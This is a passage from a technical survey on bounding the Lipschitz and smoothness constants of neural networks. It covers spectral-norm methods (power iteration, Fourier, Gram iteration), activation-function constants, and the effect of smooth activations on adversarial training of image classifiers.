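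*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre et al., 2023) lists the spectral norm of every convolution in a trained ResNet-18, which has two convolutions per branch. The norms in the first block are 6.00 and 5.34, so the block's bound, leaving out batch normalization, is 1 + 6.00 · 5.34, or about 33. The second block has norms of 7.00 and 3.82 and a bound of about 27.7, so the bound for both blocks together is about 917. The third block's shortcut has a convolution with norm 1.91, so that block's bound is 1.91 + 4.71 · 5.72, or about 28.9.

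For ResNet-50, the rules combine to give

L ≤ ‖W_first‖ · 2 · (1 + b₁)(1 + b₂)…(1 + b₁₆) · (1/7) · ‖W_last‖.

Here W_first is the initial convolution merged with its normalization, W_last is the final dense layer, and b₁ to b₁₆ are the bounds of the branches. In the four blocks with a convolution in the shortcut, that shortcut's constant again replaces the 1. Even if every shortcut and branch had a constant of 1, the blocks would contribute a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

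A Lipschitz bound L on the scores also gives one on the loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. Its length is at most √2, which it approaches when the network is almost certain of one wrong class. The loss therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 · L.

### Constants of activation functions

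An activation function acts on each number separately, so its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, is an exception because each output depends on every score. Luo and colleagues derived or collected these constants:

| Function | Formula | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(αx, x) | the larger of 1 and α |
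| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1/4 |
| Tanh | tanh(x) | 1 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | 1 |
| ELU | x for x > 0, α(eˣ − 1) otherwise | the larger of 1 and α |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | about 1.10 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x), with Φ the normal distribution function | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all e^(xⱼ) | 1/2 |

Scaman and Virmaux listed the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, but the correct value is 1/4. The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), where s is its output between 0 and 1, and this product reaches its maximum of 1/4 at s = 1/2.

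Gouk and colleagues gave softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can be lowered to 1/2. The Jacobian of softmax at probabilities p is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and its norm is the largest value of vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v over vectors v of length 1. This product is the variance of a random number that takes the value vᵢ with probability pᵢ. The variance of numbers in an interval of width w is at most w²/4, and two entries of v differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 1/2. This bound can't be improved, because two equally likely classes come arbitrarily close to it when all other probabilities are near zero.

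The old values were valid upper bounds, but higher than necessary. In a chain of ten sigmoid layers, using the corrected values lowers the product by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The correction does not affect the bound for ResNet-50, which uses ReLU and computes its scores before softmax.

Assuming a Lipschitz constant of 1 for Swish or GELU gives an underestimate, because both functions have slopes above 1 for some positive inputs. GELU is steepest at √2, where its slope is about 1.129. In a plain chain of 49 GELU layers, this assumption would make the product too small by a factor of about 380, so it would no longer be a proven bound.

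### Power iteration

The remaining task is to compute the spectral norms. Power iteration looks for the vector that a matrix W stretches most:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Multiply v by W and then by its transpose Wᵀ, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat the second step, then take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value gradually dominates. If the two largest singular values are σ₁ and σ₂, the component along the second direction shrinks relative to the first by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)² per round, so convergence is slow when the two values are nearly equal.

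The method never needs the full matrix. Gouk and colleagues run the convolution to multiply by W and the transposed convolution to multiply by Wᵀ, which deep-learning software already provides. This also accounts for the layer's actual padding and stride (how far the filter moves at each step). Scaman and Virmaux compute WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer, so the same code works for any affine layer.

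Stopping power iteration early gives a lower bound on the spectral norm, because the norm is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors v of length 1 and the method evaluates ‖Wv‖ at only one of them. On 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues found that the estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Some runs needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully.

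Underestimating each layer's norm by 3.3% would make the product over 50 layers about 81% too low. The product may still exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the product of the exact norms is usually far above it, but without a separate proof it is not a guaranteed upper bound.

Tsuzuku and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a correction that depends on how much the last round changed the estimate, multiplied by the number of inputs. With one random starting vector, they can guarantee only about a 20% probability that the corrected value is an upper bound. With 128 starting vectors, the probability that the largest corrected value is not an upper bound falls below 10⁻¹².

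### The Fourier method

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives an exact method for computing the singular values of convolutions with a stride of 1 and circular padding, in which a filter that reaches past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge.

A circular convolution with one input channel and one output channel multiplies each wave pattern by a number. The filter's Fourier transform gives these numbers, and the spectral norm is the largest of their magnitudes. For example, a filter that subtracts each value from its neighbor on a ring turns a constant pattern into zero. It doubles the size of a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1, and no pattern grows more, so its spectral norm is 2.

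With m input and m output channels, each wave frequency has an m by m matrix that describes how the channels mix. Together, these small matrices have exactly the same singular values as the whole layer. A layer with 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid therefore requires 3,136 matrices that are 64 by 64, instead of one matrix with 200,704 rows and columns. Sedghi and colleagues implement the method in two lines of code, but it is still slow for networks with many channels.

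Most image networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the circular norm is only an approximation for them. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes an algorithm that adjusts the circular singular values to fit layers without wrap-around. The circular norm is usually close, but it can be too low. In one 128-channel layer of Delattre and colleagues' ResNet-18, it is 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding reached 4.41.

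A slightly larger grid removes this problem. For a 3 by 3 filter, we can add one row and one column of zeros to the image and apply the circular convolution to the result. Wherever the filter extends past an edge of the original image, it now covers zeros, so the outputs at the original positions match those of the zero-padded layer. Adding zeros doesn't change the length of the input, and discarding the extra outputs can't increase the length of the output. The norm of the circular convolution on the larger grid is therefore an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded layer.

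Singla and Feizi avoid the many small matrices by rearranging the filter weights into four ordinary matrices. They multiply the smallest of the four spectral norms by √(hw), where h and w are the filter's height and width. For circular padding, this product is a proven upper bound on the layer's spectral norm, and it doesn't depend on the image size. An earlier heuristic used one of the four norms without the factor, which doesn't guarantee an upper bound. On a trained ResNet-18, Singla and Feizi's bound was within 1.5 times the exact norm for most layers, but for the first layer it was 28.89, while the exact norm was 15.92.

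### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues' method approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix G with its Gram matrix G\*G, where G\* is the conjugate transpose of G (the ordinary transpose if the entries are real). After t replacements, the method computes the Frobenius norm of the resulting matrix, the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes of all entries, and takes its 2ᵗ-th root.

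The proof that this is an upper bound has three steps. First, the singular values of G\*G are the squares of those of G, so after t replacements the largest one is σ₁ raised to the power 2ᵗ. Second, the Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. Third, taking the 2ᵗ-th root preserves the inequality and turns the largest singular value back into σ₁. The result is

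σ₁ ≤ (σ₁^q + σ₂^q + …)^(1/q), with q = 2ᵗ⁺¹.

As q grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum. In the worst case, when all r singular values are equal, the estimate is too large by a factor of r^(1/q). For r = 64, that is an excess of about 1.6% after seven replacements.

A matrix that stretches one coordinate by 2 and leaves the other alone has a spectral norm of 2. With (1, 1) as the starting vector for power iteration, the two methods give these values:

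| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large or too small for a computer to store, so the method divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each squaring, keeps a running record of the logarithms of these norms, and restores the scale at the end. Without this last step, the result would not be an upper bound.

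For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to all the small Fourier matrices in parallel and take the largest result. The resulting upper bound holds for the circular version of the layer, and the larger grid extends it to zero padding. Unlike power iteration, the method needs each matrix explicitly, but it converges much faster. On the random matrices, 10 rounds took 1.8 milliseconds and overestimated the norm by 0.0007%, whereas 100 rounds of power iteration took 10 milliseconds and had an error about 200 times as large.

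The bound is also differentiable, so training can penalize it. When Delattre and colleagues penalized convolution norms above 1 in a ResNet-18, every norm ended up at 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, was 93.48%, compared with 93.32% without the penalty.

### How small errors compound

Delattre and colleagues also computed whole-network bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, using different methods for the convolutions. They divided each bound by one from a power-iteration method by Ryu and colleagues, which uses zero padding and ran for 100 rounds. Besides Gram iteration and the exact Fourier method, they tested Singla and Feizi's rearranged filters and a fast formula by Araujo and colleagues. That formula is a proven upper bound, but it is accurate only for layers with a single input or output channel. The average ratios over 100 runs were:

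| Network | Gram iteration | Exact Fourier method | Rearranged filters | Araujo and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
| VGG19 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 30.6 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-18 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-34 | 1.82 | 2.15 | 4,982 | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| ResNet-50 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 3,338 | 6.7 × 10³¹ |
| ResNet-101 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 4,026 | 6.6 × 10⁶⁴ |
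| ResNet-152 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 83,900 | 2.9 × 10⁹⁶ |

For ResNet-50, Gram iteration took 0.1 seconds and the exact method 377 seconds.

The huge ratios come from modest errors that multiply across layers. In the ResNet-18, the bound from the rearranged filters overestimates the Lipschitz constants of the 17 convolutions outside the shortcuts by factors between 1.02 and 1.82, with a typical factor of 1.27. The product of these factors is about 59, which agrees with the whole-network results, where the ratio for the rearranged filters is about 60 times the ratio for Gram iteration.

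ResNet-50 has 49 convolutions outside the shortcuts. Spread evenly over them, a ratio of 1.68 is a difference of about 1% per layer, and a ratio of 3,338 is about 18%. Overestimating each layer by a factor of 4.5 is enough to reach 6.7 × 10³¹. The 1 in the residual rule reduces this growth only slightly when the branch's bound is much larger than 1.

The exact ratios deserve some caution. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation was 4,622 for the rearranged filters and 9.4 × 10³¹ for Araujo and colleagues' formula, larger than the average in both cases. Delattre and colleagues also print a rule for residual networks that adds each branch's constant to the running total, which isn't a valid upper bound. Two blocks in sequence that each compute x + 2x multiply their input by 9, but the printed rule gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Their calculation must have multiplied across blocks, though, because adding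 the short products from individual branches could not produce a ratio like 10⁹⁶.

The exact Fourier method gives almost the same result as Gram iteration, so the ratio of 1.68 doesn't mean that Gram iteration overestimates by 68%. Part of the gap comes from the reference, which uses a different kind of padding and approaches the norms from below. But these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap. For the ResNet-18, the per-layer ratios in the separate layer-by-layer test multiply to only about 1.03, while the whole-network ratio is 1.47. The reference took about 14 seconds in the layer-by-layer test but only 0.71 seconds in the whole-network comparison, so its settings probably differed.

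All of these ratios compare ways of estimating the same product, so they don't measure how far the product lies above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Even if every spectral norm is exact, the product can be far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Tighter methods have to analyze several layers together.

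## Replacing ReLU with smooth activations

The layer-by-layer rules give every ReLU network a finite bound on its Lipschitz constant, but the network's smoothness constant is generally infinite. A finite smoothness bound therefore generally requires replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function, meaning one whose slope changes continuously and at a limited rate.

### Kinks in a ReLU network

A hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, u), where u depends on the network's input. Let p be the gradient of u with respect to the input, and q the rate at which a score changes with the unit's output. The unit adds nothing to the score's gradient when u is negative and adds q · p when u is positive, so the gradient jumps by |q| · ‖p‖ wherever u crosses zero. Such a jump rules out a finite smoothness constant, as it does for ReLU itself.

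*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) proves the corresponding result for the gradient with respect to the weights, using a single unit, one training example and the squared error. The proof relies only on the jump, so it also works for the gradient with respect to the input. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) lists ReLU's smoothness constant as "not defined".

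A ReLU network can be smooth in special cases. Subtracting max(0, −x) from max(0, x) cancels their kinks and leaves the straight line x. A unit that stays on for every possible input also causes no jump in the gradient. But a trained image network has far too many units for all of its kinks to disappear in these ways.

Between the kinks, the scores are linear functions of the input, so their second derivatives at randomly chosen inputs will almost always be zero, even though the smoothness constant is infinite. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes second derivatives of the loss at the training examples, but it can't detect kinks for the same reason.

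### Constants for common activations

An activation function's smoothness constant is the maximum rate at which its slope changes. In this table, SiLU is another name for Swish. LiSHT and Mish are less common functions that appear in the experiments below.

| Function | Smoothness constant | Where the slope changes fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(6√3), about 0.096 | near ±1.32 |
| Softplus | 1/4 | 0 |
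| SiLU | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mish, x · tanh(softplus(x)) | about 0.64 | just below 0 |
| Tanh | 4/(3√3), about 0.770 | near ±0.66 |
| GELU | √(2/π), about 0.798 | 0 |
| ELU with scale 1 | 1 | just below 0 |
| CELU with scale α | 1/α | just below 0 |
| LiSHT, x · tanh(x) | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU with any other scale | none | the slope jumps at 0 |

The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid, so Singla and Feizi take the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant, 1/4, as the smoothness constant of softplus.

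For SiLU, the second derivative is s(1 − s) · (2 + x(1 − 2s)), where s is the sigmoid of x. Since x(1 − 2s) is never positive and s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, the second derivative is at most 1/2, which it reaches at x = 0. It falls below zero for larger |x|, but never by more than a few hundredths.

Some published values are wrong. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives most of the constants above, but its value for SiLU is 1/4, half the correct one. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, give 0.362 for Mish, but Mish's second derivative at zero is 0.64. Both errors are underestimates, so a smoothness bound derived from either value could be below the true constant.

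ELU is smooth only when its scale α is 1. Its slope is αeˣ below zero and 1 above zero, so the slope jumps by |α − 1| at zero. CELU replaces the negative part with α(e^(x/α) − 1). The slope of this part is e^(x/α), which approaches 1 at zero, so CELU is smooth for every positive α.

These constants are global, meaning they hold for every possible input to a unit. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that bounds restricted to the values a unit can actually receive may be much tighter. For example, if the input to a softplus unit always exceeds 5, its slope changes at a rate below 0.007, whereas the global bound is 0.25.

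### How closely softplus can imitate ReLU

Softplus has a version with an adjustable sharpness b:

(1/b) · ln(1 + e^(bx)).

The softplus function (1/b) · ln(1 + e^(bx)) lies above ReLU by (1/b) · ln(1 + e^(−b|x|)). This gap is largest at zero, where it equals (ln 2)/b. *Using the Softplus Function to Construct Alternative Link Functions* (2021) gives the same bound. The slope of softplus is the sigmoid of bx, which changes fastest at zero, at a rate of b/4.

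| Sharpness b | Largest gap from ReLU | Smoothness constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 250 |

The gap times the constant is always (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Another function could do a little better, but not much. Suppose that f is never below ReLU, never more than δ above it, and has smoothness constant M. For any h > 0, the limit on curvature gives

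f(h) + f(−h) − 2f(0) ≤ M · h².

The left side is at least h − 2δ, because f(h) is at least h, f(−h) is at least 0 and f(0) is at most δ. Setting h = 4δ gives M ≥ 1/(8δ). Any such function with the same gap as softplus at b = 100 therefore has a constant of at least 18, compared with 25 for softplus. A parabola joining the two straight parts of ReLU attains this minimum.

Penalty-based training requires γ to exceed the smoothness constant, so a sharp bend in the activation limits the size of the adversary's perturbations. Suppose the loss is a single softplus unit with sharpness b and the cost is half the squared distance. The slope of the loss never exceeds 1, so the worst perturbation has length at most 1/γ. The smoothness constant is b/4, and because γ must exceed it, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 4/b. This limit is 4 for ordinary softplus (b = 1) but 0.04 at b =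 100.

A result proved for a network with smooth activations, such as a certificate for a softplus network, doesn't carry over to the ReLU network it approximates, though researchers sometimes treat it as if it does. Katende shows that as smooth substitutes approach ReLU, their smoothness constants grow without limit. A small difference at each unit also doesn't guarantee a small change in the network. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 802,816 outputs. If all of them were at ReLU's kink, switching to softplus with b = 100 would move that layer's output vector by about 6.2, and later layers could amplify this change.

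### Smooth adversarial training on ImageNet

Sinha and colleagues recommended smooth activations because their theorems require them. They also trained a network with six hidden units to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. With their method, the ELU network's boundary was equally far from the center in every direction, while the ReLU network's was lopsided. This illustrates the difference well, but only in a very small network.

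Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, ran the first large test. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data), using a one-step attack that needs little compute and could change each color value by up to 4/255 of its range. They measured robustness as accuracy under a 200-step attack of the same size. The ReLU network reached 68.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 33.0% robustness. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised these to 69.7% and 42.3%. A ReLU network with three times as many layers reached only 39.4% robustness.

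Their explanation is that ReLU gives poor gradients. In both the attack and the weight updates, a small step can switch many units on or off and make the gradient out of date. To test this, they kept ReLU in the network but computed some of the gradients as if each unit were softplus with b = 10:

| Softplus gradients in | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
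| the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

This is good evidence, because the network computes the same kind of function in all four cases. The softplus gradients also made the one-step attack stronger, cutting the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ReLU network to 12.9% instead of 16.9%. More computation was a poor substitute for these gradients, since a second attack step during training added only 0.6 points of robustness and doubling the length of training reduced robustness by 1.8 points.

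Giving an unchanged ReLU network better gradients adds 3.9 points, less than half of the 9.3 that SiLU adds. Using softplus for the function as well as the gradients raises the gain to 5.7 points. Xie and colleagues attribute the extra gain to removing the mismatch between the function and its gradients. The remaining 3.6 points of SiLU's gain must have another source, perhaps the shape of the function.

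Xie and colleagues also varied the scale of ELU. At scale 1, where ELU is smooth, robustness was 41.1%. It fell steadily as the scale rose, to 33.2% at scale 2, while CELU at scale 2 lost only 0.5 points. They conclude that the kink in ELU at scales above 1 causes the drop. However, raising the scale of ELU to 2 also doubles its Lipschitz constant, while CELU's stays at 1. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the kink from that of a steeper function.

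Xie and colleagues present their results as practical support for the theory of Sinha and colleagues, but that theory assumes a finite smoothness constant. Xie and colleagues used ResNet-50 and kept its max-pooling layer, so their networks still had no such constant. The larger of two numbers a and b equals b + max(0, a − b), so max pooling has the same kink as ReLU. A finite constant for ResNet-50 requires replacing this layer too, for instance with average pooling.

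An activation can improve robustness even when its smoothness constant is large. SmoothReLU, another activation tested in the paper, is zero for negative inputs and x − ln(αx + 1)/α for positive ones. Its smoothness constant is α, which starts at 400 and is adjusted during training. Robustness reached 40.3% with SmoothReLU, compared with 38.7% with softplus, whose smoothness constant was 2.5.

The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18, softplus improved robustness by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but ELU and SiLU did significantly worse than ReLU. Both also had higher training errors than ReLU, by 10.6 points for ELU and 4.1 for SiLU, so they had trouble fitting even the training data.

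### Low curvature and robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robustness on the training images often keeps rising while robustness on new images falls. This is called robust overfitting. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied how it depends on the activation function. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs against a ten-step attack, which is much stronger than the one-step attack on ImageNet. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

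| Activation | Smoothness constant | Robustness on training images | On test images, end of training | On test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | none | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 33.2 points with ReLU to 7.2 with SiLU, almost entirely because SiLU did worse on the training images; the two were nearly equal on test images. The benefit was clearer on CIFAR-100, where ReLU's robust accuracy fell from 25.91% at its best checkpoint to 18.81% at the end of training, while SiLU's fell only from 25.82% to 24.29%. Low curvature thus achieved about the same robustness as stopping the training of a ReLU network early.

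Smoothness was neither necessary nor sufficient for this effect. LiSHT is smooth but overfitted more than ReLU. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs has a kink, but its gap was only 4.0 points. For functions with a kink, Singla and colleagues use the size of the jump in slope as a stand-in for curvature, so this leaky ReLU has a low curvature of 0.5 even though its smoothness constant is infinite.

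They argue that low curvature should also make networks more robust, but their results don't support this well. They varied the sharpness β in x · sigmoid(βx), which is SiLU when β = 1 and has smoothness constant β/2. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, overfitting increased, with the gap growing from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but robustness on test images at the end of training also rose, from 45.24% to 50.63%.

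### Newer tests

Yu and colleagues examined the same question over a wider range. They used softplus, SiLU and a third related function, each with adjustable sharpness, and varied the curvature (the largest second derivative) up to 50. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Robustness rose with curvature up to about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. The three functions gave almost the same results at equal curvature below 15.

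For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the member of the SiLU family whose largest second derivative is 7 reached 54.79%, compared with 51.37% for ReLU, 51.69% for GELU, 48.08% for ordinary SiLU and 43.11% for ELU. Of the commonly used smooth functions, only GELU beat ReLU, and its 0.3-point lead may be chance because Yu and colleagues trained each network once. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurred with two architectures and three methods of adversarial training.

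Their explanation is that both too little and too much curvature make the loss change more sharply with the weights. The evidence comes from networks trained normally rather than adversarially, and doesn't concern smoothness in the input. The best range of curvature may also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues had got better results with SiLU, at a curvature of 0.5, than with softplus at 2.5, the opposite of what the CIFAR results would predict.

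Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, 2025) compared eleven activation functions on CIFAR-10 and favored ReLU. With a fixed learning rate (the size of the weight updates), ReLU reached a robustness of 67.96% and SiLU 38.85%. When the learning rate decreased during training, ReLU dropped to 50.67%, behind softplus at 58.86% and CELU at 57.64%. Changing the learning rate lowered ReLU's robustness by 17 points, far more than the gains from smooth activations in the other studies. Dang and colleagues tested these networks only with a one-step attack, which is too weak to establish which of them are robust.

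The benefit also depends on the model. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) confirmed that softplus helps a ResNet-18, but found a smaller gain in larger networks. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tried smoother activations in models that rate image quality. The activations gave no strong protection on their own, but sometimes improved the results of robust training.

Some theory supports the explanation that smooth activations help by providing better gradients. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) replaces the usual smoothness condition with one that also fits ReLU networks. The new condition allows the gradient to change between two points by a multiple of their distance plus a fixed amount to account for jumps. This fixed amount does not shrink as the points get closer, and the resulting bounds permit a more rugged loss in adversarial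 training.

### Activation curvature and the size of the bound

A smooth activation lets a network have a finite smoothness constant and often improves measured robustness, but the constant can still be large. For example, the single-unit network q · SiLU(wx) has a smoothness constant of |q| · w²/2. With q = 1, this is 0.5 when w = 1 and 50 when w = 10.

The sharpness of an activation and the size of the weights are partly interchangeable. Softplus with sharpness b gives the same result as ordinary softplus if the unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by b and its outgoing weights are divided by b. Training could therefore undo the effect of choosing a low-curvature activation by enlarging some weights. This may be one reason weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, matters so much in these comparisons. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found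 that different activations need different amounts of weight decay, and that smooth ones do well only if the penalty excludes the learned scales and shifts of batch normalization.

Training does not seem to completely undo the effect of choosing a smoother activation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that less sharp softplus units lowered the measured size of a network's second derivatives, while the weights stayed about the same size. Singla and colleagues measured larger second derivatives in networks whose activations had higher curvature. But these are measurements at particular inputs, so they can't serve as upper bounds.

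In a provable bound, the curvature of each activation multiplies the steepness of the layers around it, as *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows for softplus. With the weights held fixed, switching from the most robust activation Yu and colleagues found to ordinary SiLU would divide the curvature by 14. But the Lipschitz bound for ResNet-50, which depends only on the steepness of the layers, is already around 10²⁷ before training.

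## Bounding a network's smoothness constant layer by layer

If every activation is smooth, each layer of a network has a finite smoothness constant, and a second-order composition rule combines these constants into a bound for the whole network. Singla and Feizi derived what was, to their knowledge, the first provable bound of this kind, for fully connected networks. Entesari and colleagues later gave a more general derivation that also covers convolutions, residual blocks and networks with many outputs. In the formulas below, L is a Lipschitz constant and M is a smoothness constant.

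### The second-order composition rule

Suppose a network applies g and then f. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the composition at x is Df(g(x)) · Dg(x), where D stands for the Jacobian. To find out how fast this product can change, Entesari and colleagues compare it with the same product at a second input x′ and split the difference into two parts:

Df(g(x)) · [Dg(x) − Dg(x′)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(x′))] · Dg(x′).

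Let d be the distance between x and x′. In the first part, Df has spectral norm at most Lip(f), and the bracket has norm at most Smooth(g) · d. In the second part, the two outputs of g are at most Lip(g) · d apart, so the bracket has norm at most Smooth(f) · Lip(g) · d. The factor Dg(x′) contributes another Lip(g). Adding the parts and dividing by d gives

Smooth(f ∘ g) ≤ Lip(f) · Smooth(g) + Smooth(f) · Lip(g)².

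For sin(3x), the inner function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3 and smoothness constant 0, and the sine has both constants equal to 1. The rule gives 1 · 0 + 1 · 3² = 9, which is the exact smoothness constant. The 3 is squared because the sine's input changes three times as fast as x, and the chain rule multiplies the slope by another 3.

The rule can also overestimate, because it assumes that both parts reach their maximum at the same place and point in the same direction. For example, applying softplus K times in a row gives ln(K + eˣ), whose slope is a sigmoid shifted sideways. The smoothness constant of this function is therefore 1/4 for every K, but the rule gives K/4.

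### Constants for single layers

Take a layer σ(Wx + b) whose activation σ has smoothness constant h. Linear operations have no curvature, so the composition rule gives the layer a constant of h · ‖W‖². Entesari and colleagues improve on this by looking at the units one at a time. When the input moves by d, the input to a unit changes by at most d times the length of that unit's row in W. The layer's constant is therefore at most

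h · ‖W‖ · (length of the longest row of W).

No row of a matrix is longer than the matrix's spectral norm, so using the row length instead never makes the bound worse. For a large square matrix of independent random weights, the spectral norm is about twice the row length, so this substitution roughly halves the bound.

A residual block Hx + Gσ(Wx) has a smoothness constant of at most h · ‖G‖ · ‖W‖ times the largest row norm of W. The shortcut Hx is linear, so it adds no curvature to the block, but it raises the block's Lipschitz constant and so magnifies the curvature of the other blocks.

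This approach compares Jacobians at two points and does not require a second derivative. It therefore covers ELU with scale 1, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps at zero.

### Unrolling the rule over many layers

Applying the composition rule repeatedly to a network of K layers gives

M ≤ the sum over k = 1, …, K of (L_K · … · L_{k+1}) · M_k · (L_{k−1} · … · L_1)².

Each term in the bound contains the curvature of one layer, multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers and the squared Lipschitz constants of all earlier layers.

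Singla and Feizi's bound has the same structure. They start from an exact formula for the Hessian of a single score, which is the matrix of its second derivatives. The formula adds up one term, BᵀCB, for each hidden layer. B is the Jacobian of the layer's inputs with respect to the picture, and C is a diagonal matrix whose entries are each unit's second derivative times that unit's effect on the score. B appears twice in each term, so the bound contains the square of its norm. They bound each unit's effect on the score separately by multiplying matrices of the weights' absolute values.

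The bound can be tighter for a network with only one hidden layer. In that case, only the second derivatives of the activations in the formula depend on the input image, so each can be set to its most extreme value. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrices give separate limits on upward and downward curvature.

A network whose layers all have softplus activations and weight matrices of spectral norm 2 illustrates the growth with depth. Softplus has a slope of at most 1 and a smoothness constant of 1/4, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and a smoothness constant of at most 1/4 · 2² = 1. The last column shows the same network with weight matrices of spectral norm 1.

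| Layers | Lipschitz bound, norm 2 | Smoothness bound, norm 2 | Smoothness bound, norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 2.5 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 12.5 |

When each layer has norm 2, the smoothness bound is about half the square of the Lipschitz bound. In a ten-layer network, the last layer contributes 4⁹, or 262,144, to the smoothness bound, while the first contributes 2⁹, or 512. When each layer has norm 1, all layers contribute equally, so the bound grows only linearly with depth.

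A network's curvature can actually grow this fast. In a network of ten layers with one unit each, we can choose the biases so that at some input the first nine units are far out on the steep side of softplus and the last is at its bend. The slope entering the last layer is then almost 2⁹, and the curvature of the whole network at that point is almost 262,144. The bound is therefore at most about twice as large as necessary for the worst network with these weight norms. A trained network may be far from that worst case, but a bound that uses only the norms gives the same value for both.

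Residual networks have the same problem even when their branches have small Lipschitz constants. If each branch has the form Gσ(Wx), with softplus activations and both matrices of norm 1, the branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The shortcut adds 1, so the rule gives the block a constant of 2. Ten such blocks have a smoothness bound of 130,944.

### From scores to loss

Penalty-based training needs the smoothness constant of the loss, so the composition rule has to cover one more step. The cross-entropy loss has a Lipschitz constant of √2 with respect to the scores. Its gradient is the vector of softmax probabilities minus a fixed vector, so its smoothness constant is the Lipschitz constant of softmax, 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that this value holds for every p-norm, a family of ways to measure distance that includes the Euclidean one, and that no smaller value does.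 If the scores have constants L and M, the rule gives

smoothness constant of the loss ≤ √2 · M + L²/2.

The second term remains even when the scores are linear in the input, because the loss itself is curved.

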